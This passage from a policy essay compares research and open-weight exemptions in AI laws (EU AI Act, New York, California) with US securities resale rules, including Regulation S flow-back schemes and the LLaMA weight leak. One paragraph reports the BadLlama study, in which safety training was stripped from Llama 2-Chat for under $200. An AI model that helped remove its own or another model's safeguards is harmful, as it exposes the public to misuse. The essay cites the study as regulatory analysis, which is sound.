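Compliance can also be expensive and slow. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, point out that small research centres rarely have compliance staff, and that approvals can delay a project until its question is out of date. They worry that researchers will choose topics for legal safety and avoid important but sensitive areas such as medicine. They want detailed guidelines and predictable safe harbors, which is roughly what companies wanted from the SEC before Regulation D.

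These arguments are strong for most of what the EU Act covers, which includes systems of every size. A team of four testing software on old X-rays shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether it is exempt. The arguments are much weaker for New York's law. A university that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to write a transparency report, and publishing the weights of such a model could affect far more people than publishing those of a small one. The EU Act currently applies the same "sole purpose" test to small research systems and to general-purpose models large enough to count as a systemic risk, but a sensible rule might be generous with the first and stricter with the second.

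The European Commission may clear up some of the uncertainty. According to Interoperable Europe, one of its websites, stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, and the Commission has planned guidelines on the Act for 2026.

### A university model in a spin-out company

An invented example shows how the texts differ. A private university in New York with annual revenue of $2 billion spends $140 million training a model, using slightly more than 10^26 operations, to study how large models learn. Two years later it gives a small company founded by its professors an exclusive commercial licence and a copy of the weights. The university keeps ownership of the model. The company does no further training and sells access to the model, including to customers in the EU.

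This is who would probably have the developer's duties, with an outright sale of all rights for comparison:

| Text | During the research | After the licence | After an outright sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first version | Nobody | University | Company |
| New York, rewritten version | Nobody | University | University |
| California | University | University | University |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | University or company | University or company |

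In both New York versions, whether the university stays exempt after granting the licence depends on the words "to the extent". Selling a commercial licence is hard to call academic research, so the university should lose its exemption for that transaction. But universities often treat the commercial use of discoveries as part of their mission, and this one could argue that the licence fees pay for its laboratory. If a court accepted that argument, neither party would have any duties, because the university would be exempt and the company trained nothing.

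The deleted transfer clause would not have moved the duties to the company under the licence, because it applied only when the seller kept no rights, and universities commonly keep the right to use their own inventions in teaching and research. The deletion matters more for an outright sale, where the clause would have moved the duties to the buyer. Under the rewritten version, a company that buys the model and runs it unchanged is not a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has to renew its disclosure statement when a model changes owner, but this doesn't make the new owner a developer.

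If the company fine-tunes the model, its position under the rewritten version is less clear. The total of 10^26 includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Someone could read this to mean that a day of fine-tuning makes the company the developer of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the definition would exclude the company. If the company counted as a frontier developer, its own revenue would be far too small to trigger the heavier duties. But if the university controlled the company, the two would be affiliates, and the university's $2 billion would count towards the $500 million threshold.

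California's law would apply from the beginning, so the university would have to publish a framework and send the state its summaries of the risks from internal use while the model was still a research project. Supporters of an academic exemption object to these early obligations, but nobody would have to decide when the research ended.

In the EU, the exemption ends once the model has a commercial purpose. Because the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act would also presume that it poses a systemic risk. The Act is less clear about who would owe the duties. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The company sells the model under its own name but licensed it ready-made, so it only partly meets this definition, and the university might remain the provider.

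Whoever is responsible would have to document how the university trained the model two years earlier. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether anyone must check a trained model's compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. It would be difficult if the university had kept few records because it was exempt at the time. An exemption could avoid this problem by requiring basic records from the start, even if nobody ever asks for them.

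New York could close most of its gap by restoring the transfer clause and extending it to licences. Anyone who obtains a copy of a frontier model from an exempt university and makes it available to others would then have the developer's duties. This is an inference from the texts, and no legislature appears to have considered it.

### What accreditation leaves out

Agencies that accredit American colleges look at teaching, staff and finances, so accreditation doesn't show whether a university can keep a dangerous model under control. University networks also serve thousands of students and visitors, so a university may find it harder to guard model weights than a company with a dedicated security team would.

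An institution's status is a somewhat better guide to its purpose. A university has less reason than a company to hurry a product to market. This would justify a lighter duty to publish plans for commercial deployment, but not dropping security requirements.

Rule 501 is also meant to protect the buyer, whereas a laboratory's mistakes can harm outsiders who never accepted the risk. Expertise or status alone therefore can't justify an exemption, but a legislature can still exempt some research if it sets conditions that protect outsiders directly.

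REACH does this for chemicals. Under European Chemicals Agency guidance, Pistillo reports, conditions are "controlled" when measures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. Examples include allowing only qualified people to use the substance and collecting the waste. An AI version might require a laboratory to keep weights on restricted machines, give access only to named people, log what they do, and delete spare copies when the project ends. The EU Act requires nothing like this. Under Recital 25, in the text on the AI Act Explorer, researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the recital doesn't specify any security measures.

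Checking containment would cost more than checking a list of accredited colleges, because someone would have to inspect the laboratory or at least read its plans. That cost would be modest next to a $140 million training run but unreasonable for the team with the X-rays.

New York's exemption is also broader than it needs to be. In the New York State Senate's text, nothing in the law applies to an exempt university's academic research, so the university does not even have to report critical safety incidents arising from it. If someone stole a university's frontier model and people were injured as a result, the university would not have to tell the office that administers the law. Anyone may still report an incident voluntarily, because the office has to accept reports from the public. Securities law is stricter, because its fraud rules still cover exempt sales. New York could similarly exempt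 universities from publishing frameworks but still require them to report incidents, which would add no work for a university unless an incident occurred.

### Vetted access

AI companies have begun to run their own kind of accreditation. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it said are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI also has trusted-access programs.

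Vetted access is a better guide to risk than a university's accreditation, because the company can ask who the user is and why they need the model. A biomedical institute can have a good reason to use capabilities that the company withholds from the public. The company also keeps the weights, so it can close an account if it sees misuse. New York has no comparable way to withdraw its exemption from one careless university. Still, an organisation's field of work doesn't show how well it supervises its staff or protects its passwords. The company also has a commercial interest in approving applications, and may not want to turn away a large customer.

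Vetting is weaker when users receive the model itself. The Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licence, as Atkinson describes it, required users to submit risk reports and allowed the institute to publish the names of those who misused its models or data. The institute learned who was using its work and for what, but mostly from the users themselves. The threat of being named might deter a university that cares about its reputation, but it probably wouldn't deter a criminal.

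Vetted access is also legally separate from an exemption. A company that provides a model to approved customers for ordinary use has still deployed it under the state laws and must issue a transparency report. Researchers who can use someone else's model may not need to train their own, and so may not need an exemption. But vetted access does not suit all research. Studying how a model computes its answers usually requires the weights. Repeating an experiment requires a model that stays the same, and a company can change or retire its model in the middle of a study. Atkinson, who opposes most special treatment for open models, says they benefit researchers by offering both stability and access to their inner workings.

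## Resale: how exempt securities reached the public

In New York, when a university sells its model outright, the buyer can end up with none of a developer's duties. Securities law would have a much larger gap if its exemptions depended only on the first buyer. Suppose a company sells a million unregistered shares to an accredited investor, who sells them to the public through a broker the next day. The public then owns the same shares it would have bought in a registered offering, but without a prospectus. The accredited investor test would have applied only to the first buyer, who could do without a prospectus and no longer owns the shares.

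### When a buyer becomes an underwriter

The 1933 Act deals with this by defining "underwriter" unusually widely. In everyday use, an underwriter is an investment bank that manages a share offering. Section 2(a)(11) also covers anyone who buys from the issuer "with a view to" distributing the securities to the public, and anyone who takes part in the distribution, even indirectly. Lawyers call these people statutory underwriters. No underwriter can use section 4(a)(1), the exemption that lets ordinary people sell shares without registering them.

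The SEC's *Revisions to Rules 144 and 145* (2007) explains that private individuals can be underwriters if they act as "links in a chain of transactions" between the issuer and the public. The investor who resells on Tuesday is almost certainly one of those links, so the sale breaks section 5. (In 2020 a federal court applied the same reasoning to the buyers in Telegram's token sale.)

The definition is weak because it depends on what the buyer intended at the time of purchase. Someone who sells after ten months may have planned to all along, or may have decided to sell only after losing a job. Before 1972, lawyers had to infer the buyer's intention from later events, mainly how long the buyer had held the securities and whether their circumstances had changed unforeseeably. The SEC concluded that relying on these factors alone had made the law uncertain.

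### Rule 144 and the waiting period

In 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, which replaced the inquiry into intention with conditions that a seller can check. Anyone who meets them is not an underwriter, and the next buyer receives shares free of restriction. The rule applies to restricted securities and to any shares sold by affiliates, who are people with control over the company, such as a dominant shareholder. In outline, the conditions are these:

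- Current information about the company is publicly available.
- The seller has held any restricted securities for a minimum period.
- Sales in any three months stay within a volume limit, which for listed shares is the larger of 1% of the class and an average week's trading.
- The seller uses an ordinary broker's transaction or one of a few similar methods.
- The seller files a notice, Form 144, if the sale is above a certain size.

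The volume limit and the restrictions on selling methods make it hard to run what amounts to a public offering through a broker. The SEC has relaxed the waiting period twice:

| Rules in force | Earliest resale | Free of nearly all conditions, for non-affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1997 change | 2 years | 3 years |
| After the 1997 change | 1 year | 2 years |
| From February 2008, company that files regular reports with the SEC | 6 months | 6 months (the information condition lasts until 1 year) |
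| From February 2008, other companies | 1 year | 1 year |

The shorter period applies to companies that file reports, because anyone can read their audited accounts in the SEC's online database. Affiliates have to meet the other conditions no matter how long they wait.

The six-month waiting period is supposed to show that the buyer has taken a real investment risk and is not just passing the shares along, so it doesn't begin until the buyer has paid in full. The same person doesn't have to bear that risk throughout. If one investor outside the company sells privately to another, the period keeps running, so someone who buys after five months may have to wait only one more.

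An investor can also wait six months while bearing very little risk, by hedging (making a second trade that gains if the shares fall). In 2007 the SEC proposed pausing the holding period for up to six months while an investor was hedged. Some commenters objected that this would make it harder for companies to raise money, and the final rule left it out. The omission weakens the rule, because the SEC justified the six-month period as a "reasonable indication" that the investor has taken on economic risk.

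### Legends and transfer agents

Restricted shares usually carry the same votes and dividends as the company's other shares, so buyers and brokers need a way to tell them apart. The usual method is a restrictive legend, a notice on the share certificate that forbids resale without registration or an exemption. A separate identification number can distinguish restricted shares that exist only electronically.

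Shareholders who meet the conditions of Rule 144 still cannot sell to the public until the legend is removed. According to an SEC guide for investors, only a transfer agent (the firm that keeps the company's register of shareholders) can remove it, and only with the issuer's consent, usually given in a letter from the issuer's lawyer. The check therefore happens before the sale, when it can still prevent harm.

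But the check depends heavily on the issuer's honesty. The SEC treats removal as a matter for the issuer alone and doesn't normally intervene in disputes, which fall under state law. Continental Stock Transfer's *Restricted Securities* describes a lighter procedure for non-affiliates who have held their shares for more than 12 months, provided the company has never been a shell (a company with little or no business of its own). The agent accepts a form signed by a company officer in place of a legal opinion. That is reasonable for an ordinary investor with an old certificate, but it offers much less protection when the company itself wants its unregistered shares to reach the public, as happened in the 1990s.

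### Rule 144A: a closed market for institutions

Rule 144A, which the SEC adopted in April 1990, limits who may buy restricted securities instead of making holders wait to sell them. A holder other than the issuer can resell immediately, but only to "qualified institutional buyers", such as insurers and pension funds. Most types of institution qualify only if they own and invest at least $100 million in the securities of companies they are not affiliated with. These buyers can resell to other qualified institutions on the same terms. In a typical deal, an investment bank buys a whole bond issue from a company and immediately resells it to institutions.

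The securities remain restricted, so they circulate among large institutions until the Rule 144 period ends or the company registers them. Because every new owner has to pass the test, institutions can resell to each other without waiting, but they can't buy on Monday and sell to the public on Tuesday. The rule also excludes securities of the same class as those already listed on an American exchange, because restricted and unrestricted versions of one share would be easy to mix up.

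This kind of closed market suits bonds that institutions would have bought anyway. It doesn't help a small company whose likely investors are individuals, because even wealthy individuals can't qualify to buy. Many small companies looked abroad for money instead.

### Regulation S and the 40-day loophole

The SEC adopted Regulation S in the same month as Rule 144A. It reasoned that if a sale really takes place abroad, the other country's laws should protect the buyers. It based many of the regulation's conditions on existing practice, which came mostly from sales of foreign companies' securities and American companies' bonds. The market had no established procedures for selling American companies' shares abroad, as the SEC acknowledged in *Offshore Offers and Sales* (1997), and the problems began with those sales.

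The regulation imposed a "restricted period" on these sales, during which the company and its distributors could not sell the shares to Americans. The period lasted 40 days for American companies that filed regular reports with the SEC. For those that did not, it lasted a year and came with other safeguards, including legends.

The 40-day restriction applied to the company and its distributors. Its expiry did not give foreign buyers permission to resell in the United States, and a buyer who had planned from the start to resell there was a statutory underwriter. But the shares were not restricted securities under Rule 144 and looked freely tradable, so some buyers acted as if all restrictions ended after 40 days.

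In June 1995 the SEC's *Problematic Practices Under Regulation S* set out how the schemes worked. Some companies or their distributors created offshore shell entities, "parked" shares with them for 40 days and then collected the proceeds of an American resale. Others sold to outside investors at discounts so large that they were in effect a fee for holding the shares. Some buyers paid with promissory notes (written promises to pay later), which they expected to repay out of the resale. These buyers risked nothing if they had no other assets or if the company could claim only the shares. Buyers could also sell the stock short in the United States during the 40 days, which immediately passed the risk to American investors.

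### A flow-back trade in numbers

A hypothetical American company has 10 million shares trading at $10 each, for a market value of $100 million. It needs cash quickly, so it sells 1 million new shares to an offshore fund at $7.80 each, raising $7.8 million. The 22% discount was about the average that SEC economists found for such sales.

At the same time, the fund borrows 1 million of the company's existing shares and sells them in New York at $10, before the market knows about the new ones. Once the 40 days are over, it uses its new shares to repay the loan. Ignoring borrowing costs, its profit is

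1,000,000 × ($10.00 − $7.80) = $2.2 million.

That is a return of 28% in under six weeks, whatever happens to the share price. With a promissory note, the fund would not need $7.8 million of its own.

The company is now worth $107.8 million, counting the new cash, and has 11 million shares. Each share is therefore worth $9.80, and the losses are as follows:

| Who | Shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
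| Offshore fund | 1 million | +$2.2 million |
| Existing shareholders | 10 million | −$2.0 million |
| Americans who bought at $10 | 1 million | −$0.2 million |

The existing shareholders lose the most, through dilution, though they took no part in the trade. They would have lost from a discounted sale to any buyer, but a buyer who had to keep the shares and bear the risk would have had more reason to ask for the discount. The new American shareholders lose less money, but they are the people registration is meant to protect, and they bought without learning that the company was issuing shares at $7.80. The company's managers get their cash without the delay of registration.

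The fund could do well even without the short sale. Suppose the share price starts at $9.80, has no tendency to rise or fall, and has an annual volatility of 60%, which is plausible for a small company. Under a standard model of share prices, the chance that the price is below $7.80 is about 15% after 40 days and about 47% after a year. Extending the waiting period to a year therefore makes a fairly safe trade much more like an ordinary investment.

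### The 1998 repair

The SEC took eight years to close the loophole. It had brought an enforcement case by June 1992, and a *Wall Street Journal* report described the SEC's concerns in April 1994. After the 1995 warning, the SEC required companies to report these sales within 15 days, starting in November 1996. By then, *Barron's had run an article on "How Foreign Investors Profit at the Expense of Americans". The SEC proposed new rules in February 1997, and its *Offshore Offers and Sales* (1998) adopted a modified version that took effect on April 27, 1998.

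For shares in American companies that file reports, the main changes were these:

| | 1990 rules | 1998 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No sales to Americans by the company or its distributors | 40 days | 1 year |
| Status of the shares | Not restricted merely because of the foreign sale | Restricted under Rule 144 |
| Legend | Common in practice, but optional | Compulsory |
| Buyer's undertakings | None required by the rule | Certify that they are not American, and agree to limits on resale and hedging |
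| Improper transfers | No specific duty on the company | Company must refuse to register them |
| Purchase with a promissory note | No specific limit | Rule 144 clock starts only if the buyer is fully liable and provides other collateral |

The SEC also renamed the restricted period the "distribution compliance period", to avoid confusing the seller's 40 days with the buyer's freedom to resell. It added a rule that a resale abroad does not "wash off" a share's restricted status. Otherwise a holder could have sold restricted shares to a friend in London and bought them back without the restrictions.

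Company reports suggested that about 500 companies made 550 such sales a year, and the SEC expected the new rules to affect over $5 billion of sales. If the average discount of 22% applied to all $5 billion, buyers paid about $1.4 billion less than the market price. Not all of that was abuse, because large blocks of shares in risky companies normally sell at some discount.

Several commenters said that the rules would cut off foreign money and that many foreign exchanges refused to list shares with legends. The SEC accepted this objection for foreign companies, where it had seen no comparable abuse, and left them out of the rules. It also left out ordinary bonds. American companies had to comply, but they could still advertise abroad and sell to any number of unsophisticated foreign buyers.

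### Rule 504 and microcap fraud

The other failure began with an attempt to help very small businesses. Rule 504, part of Regulation D, originally allowed a public offering only if the company registered the offering in a state that required a disclosure document for investors. In July 1992 the SEC removed this condition and all limits on resale. A company that did not report to the SEC could now advertise and sell up to $1 million of shares in 12 months to anyone without a disclosure document, and the buyers could usually resell at once. The SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, said at the time that the changes maintained "sufficient regulatory safeguards".

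The SEC was relying on the states to require registration of public offerings. Most still did, but New York and the District of Columbia did not. The SEC's *Revision of Rule 504 of Regulation D, the "Seed Capital" Exemption* (1999) describes how promoters used this gap to run "pump and dump" schemes. They arranged for a "microcap" company, with a tiny market value and little public information, to "sell" shares to nominees in a place that did not require registration. The nominees passed the shares to brokers, who telephoned strangers and sold them the stock at rising prices. When the brokers ran out of shares, they stopped supporting the price, and the buyers lost most or all of their money.

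The $1 million limit did little to contain the damage because it applied only to the first sale. A company could sell 10 million shares to nominees at 10 cents each and reach the limit exactly. If brokers then resold the shares to the public at an average of $2, the public would pay $20 million.

On December 18, 1997, after an undercover investigation by federal prosecutors and the FBI, the SEC filed five civil actions against 58 defendants for manipulating the market in microcap shares. In May 1998 it proposed to restrict the resale of all Rule 504 shares for a year. Almost all the commenters objected, arguing that honest companies would have to sell shares at a large discount, even when they had registered with a state and given investors full disclosure.

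The final version, in force from April 7, 1999, was narrower. Rule 504 shares are now restricted by default, and the company may not advertise them. A company can still issue freely tradable shares if it registers in a state that requires a public disclosure document and gives every buyer that document before the sale. It can also use a state exemption that allows advertising but limits sales to accredited investors. The standard state form had 50 detailed questions and cost about $30,000 on average to prepare and file, or 3% of a $1 million offering. Companies filed 2,988 notices under Rule 504 in 1998, but the SEC believed that most were for private sales and that relatively few needed the public route.

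### Why marking the shares helped

Most of these resales were already illegal before the SEC changed the rules. The offshore funds and the nominees had bought with a view to distribution, so they were underwriters and had no exemption. Regulation S and Regulation D also excluded any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even one that met every technical condition. But a plan was hard to prove one case at a time, against buyers who might be abroad and had probably already sold the shares.

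Restricted status largely removes the need to prove that anyone planned to resell to the public. The restriction stays with the share, so it binds later owners who never dealt with the company. A transfer agent can refuse to register a sale after checking a legend and a date, without deciding whether anyone is lying. (Licences on model weights are also meant to bind later users, but there is no transfer agent to block further copies.) The waiting period removes much of the profit, since few people will hold a doubtful stock for a year just to collect a discount. Regulation S combines all these measures. Under Rule 504, a company can avoid the waiting period by disclosing the information the public would otherwise lack.

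These repairs did not end the abuse of unregistered shares. In 2007 the SEC was still worried that shell companies could be used to distribute shares to the public, and it amended Rule 144 to bar its use for reselling their shares. The ban generally lifts only after a shell has become a real business and published information about itself for a year. Promoters had apparently moved to companies where a required wait before resale gave little protection, because there was no business for the investor to take a risk on.

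### What the restrictions cost

Investors pay less for shares they can't sell, so restrictions make it more expensive for honest companies to raise money. The SEC's 1998 release cites a study by Michael Hertzel and Richard Smith that found an average discount of about 20% on restricted shares sold between 1980 and 1987. Another study found 34% for 1981 to 1988. Both periods fall under the old two-year rule. At a 20% discount, a company whose shares trade at $10 has to issue 1.25 million shares instead of 1 million to raise $10 million. At 34%, it has to issue about 1.52 million.

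The wait probably doesn't account for the whole discount. Buyers of private placements may also want compensation for investigating the company, and companies that sell privately are often in difficulty. Regulation S shares sold at an average discount of 22%, even though their buyers expected to wait only 40 days. Hertzel and Smith found about the same discount for shares with a two-year wait. Perhaps the Regulation S companies were much riskier, but part of the discount may also have been a fee for evading registration.

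Supporters of looser resale rules argue that a shorter wait reduces the discount and lets small companies avoid worse alternatives, such as bonds that convert into very large numbers of new shares. They told the SEC in 2007 that the internet had made markets faster and more efficient, and two wanted a wait of only three or four months. One commenter warned that small companies would use the shorter wait to avoid registration altogether. The SEC acknowledged that this might happen but thought cheaper capital justified the risk.

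The 2008 changes also reduced the information the SEC received. It had been getting about 60,500 Form 144 notices a year, about 45% of them for restricted shares held by non-affiliates. Those holders no longer have to file, so roughly 27,000 notices a year would have disappeared. Most were surely routine, but a cluster of notices for one obscure company could have been an early sign of a distribution to the public. A regulator needs such signs more when it shortens a waiting period.

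The SEC plans to loosen Rule 144 again. LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026) lists an amendment that would make the safe harbor available in more cases, with a proposal due in October 2026. The SEC does not appear to have published the proposal by early December.

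## Exemptions for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer usually qualifies for an open-weight exemption by releasing the model to everyone at once, with as few conditions as possible on what they do with it. This is almost the opposite of Rule 144 and Regulation S, under which exempt shares can reach the American public only after a waiting period or on other conditions, and a transfer agent can refuse a sale that breaks those conditions.

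### The EU exemptions

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. People use systems, such as chatbots, which combine a model with an interface and other components. The Act exempts a model's provider from some duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. Article 53(2) exempts the provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

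Providers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will enforce the Act in line with them.

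The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that an open licence and transparency are not sufficient reason to excuse their providers. Because the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only above 10^23 operations, the exemption mostly matters for models between 10^23 and the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. At the chip prices used for the university example, that range is about $140,000 to $14 million of computing.

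Some very capable models fall within this range. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests when DeepSeek published it in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

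6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a third of the EU's line, before counting the later training in reasoning. Unless the Commission designates such a model as a systemic risk, the provider can use the exemption.

The exemption for systems is broader. Under Article 2(12), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act doesn't apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless it is high-risk, involves a prohibited practice or has transparency duties, as chatbots do. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), which exempts people who publish open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from having to sign written agreements with makers of high-risk systems.

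The EU amended the Act in 2026 but seems to have left the exemption for models unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the text as of July 27, 2026, marks no change to the open-source paragraph. The amendments affected the exemption for systems indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a high-risk open-source system falls within the Act, but few duties apply to it.

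### Which licences qualify

In the European Commission's view, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of those rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The provider can still require credit, or require that later versions carry the same terms. It can verify users' identities for security reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

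The model must also be free of charge. Under the Commission's interpretation, a provider does not qualify if it makes users buy support before they can use the model, or if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts as charging, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. Providers may still offer optional paid services, including a premium version with extra features.

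Suppose a company in Paris trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights and the other required information. The result depends on its terms:

| Terms of release | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 | Yes | Grants all four rights and asks for little more than credit |
| Free, except for services with over 100 million monthly users | No | A cap on users restricts use |
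| Free for non-commercial use only | No | Same problem; a paid licence for businesses would also count as charging |
| Permissive licence, with hosting for a fee | Yes, if users can run the model elsewhere | Hosting is an optional service |

The fourth result is the least certain. The recital on charging (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 103*) covers components that a provider monetises through technical support or other services, "including through a software platform". That wording could cover paid hosting even if the weights are free. The Commission's contrary reading makes more commercial sense, because hosting is one of the main ways to earn money from an open model, but the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

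The second result will matter to more companies. Since July 2023, Meta's Llama licences have required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The cap affects almost no one who downloads the model, but the provider would still lose the exemption because of it. inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises the Act for inviting "open washing", in which developers call a model open but attach restrictive terms. It gives LLaMA as an example. The Commission's licence test addresses much of that criticism, but it doesn't help people who want to rebuild the model from scratch, since a provider can qualify without releasing the training data.

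A company that fails the test can still publish its model if it writes the documentation, which would cost little compared with $7 million of computing. The exemption is probably worth more to small non-profits and university groups, but they are the developers most likely to want a non-commercial licence, which would make them lose the exemption.

Atkinson's proposed safe harbor for scientific institutions would require non-commercial terms and limit access to verified researchers. Either condition would disqualify a release from the EU's exemption for open models. The EU lifts documentation duties because the public can examine an open model for itself, which is harder when the model is restricted. Public access is a reasonable basis for excusing documentation, but it would be a poor basis for excusing safety duties because it also lets anyone misuse the model.

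### Companies that modify an open model

People who download an open model often fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. The Act doesn't define when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission would treat them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is computing, and a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

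If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about $4.6 million of computing at the same prices. For other models, it is a third of 10^23. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. According to the guidelines, few modifications may meet it today, and the test is mainly forward-looking.

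The rule spares ordinary developers a lot of pointless work, but computing is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. At $2 a chip-hour, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. Meta used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations to train the original on 2 trillion tokens, so the modification took about 0.1% as much computing. Gade and colleagues could have used more than 300 times as much computing as they did without reaching one-third of the original amount.

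The Commission could still decide that such a modification had significantly changed the systemic risk of a larger model, because the compute threshold is only indicative. But in most cases, the original provider would remain responsible. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold on the grounds that a provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that a provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of its safeguards with little compute.

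The rules also leave a gap like the one for university models in New York. For example, an exempt provider could publish an open model, and a second company could fine-tune it slightly and sell the result under a closed licence. An open licence has to permit this unless it requires the same terms for later versions. The first company has no documentation duty because its release was open, and the second has none because its changes are too small to make it a provider. A hospital software firm that buys the modified model can read the public information about the original, but the rules for models don't entitle it to any information about the changes. The Commission could close this gap by requiring anyone who sells a closed version of an exempt model to document their changes. The burden would be small, since modifiers whose changes are large enough to make them providers already have to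 document only those changes. This analysis is an inference from the guidelines, which don't discuss the case.

Providers of closed models can use contracts to protect themselves. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests terms that give the provider audit rights, restrict fine-tuning, and require modifiers to supply documentation and pay any fines they cause. Orrick warns that such terms could be risky for open-source models. For example, a ban on certain kinds of fine-tuning would conflict with the right to modify the model. A provider that wants to keep track of later versions may therefore have to give up the exemption.

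A provider outside the EU can also clearly exclude use of its model on the EU market. A company that later builds the model into a product for sale in the EU then becomes the provider instead. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Regulation S had a similar problem with shares that were sold abroad and soon returned to the United States, but the European Commission at least identifies who is responsible if the model enters the EU market.

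### American and Chinese rules

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It left "published" weights uncontrolled. American export regulations treat technology as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, so here too a developer qualified for the exemption by giving up control of who could use the weights. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

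President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary program in which the government can test advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the program's framework on August 4. According to the article, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released".

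This exemption was in doubt almost immediately. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says the exemption covers American open-weight models, which might face review later if their capabilities jumped. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), the White House was reportedly preparing by August 13 to include powerful open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that the administration hadn't published the framework it finalized in August, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell exactly what the exemption now covers.

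An extension wouldn't have to contradict the sentence about released models, because the government could test an open model before its release. But the framework is for American developers, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If a new open release of a restricted technology needs a simplified licence, Chinese officials could check it before publication. The American rule of 2025 had no such check, so a company with a controlled model could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights.

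The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no open-weight exemption, so a developer that releases a frontier model's weights must still publish the usual transparency report. But some provisions lose much of their effect once the weights are public. A large developer's plans for securing weights only have to cover unreleased models. California counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but an open licence gives nearly everyone authorized access. Other kinds of incident still count, though the developer may never hear about them because it can't see how people use their copies.

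People who modify an open frontier model would probably escape these laws, as would a spin-out company that fine-tunes a university's model. Read literally, the fine-tuning clause would treat a student who fine-tuned such a model and posted the result as a frontier developer, who must report any critical incident to New York within 72 hours. A court would probably avoid that result. Even if it didn't, the student would owe only a short transparency report and incident reports, and wouldn't face the main civil penalties. DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power that would bring it under these laws.

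### The LLaMA leak

Meta once tried something close to a private placement of model weights. On February 24, 2023, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On March 3, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people download files from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

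Within about ten days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. By then, a Stanford team with authorized access had also fine-tuned the smallest model for under $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model, a form of distillation. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to the leaked models, and allowed most commercial use.

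Meta had chosen who received the weights and limited what they could do with them, but one unauthorized copy was enough to defeat both precautions. The licence could still deter people who cared about breaking it, such as a large company, which would have been unwise to build a product on leaked weights. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't worry about a copyright claim from Meta.

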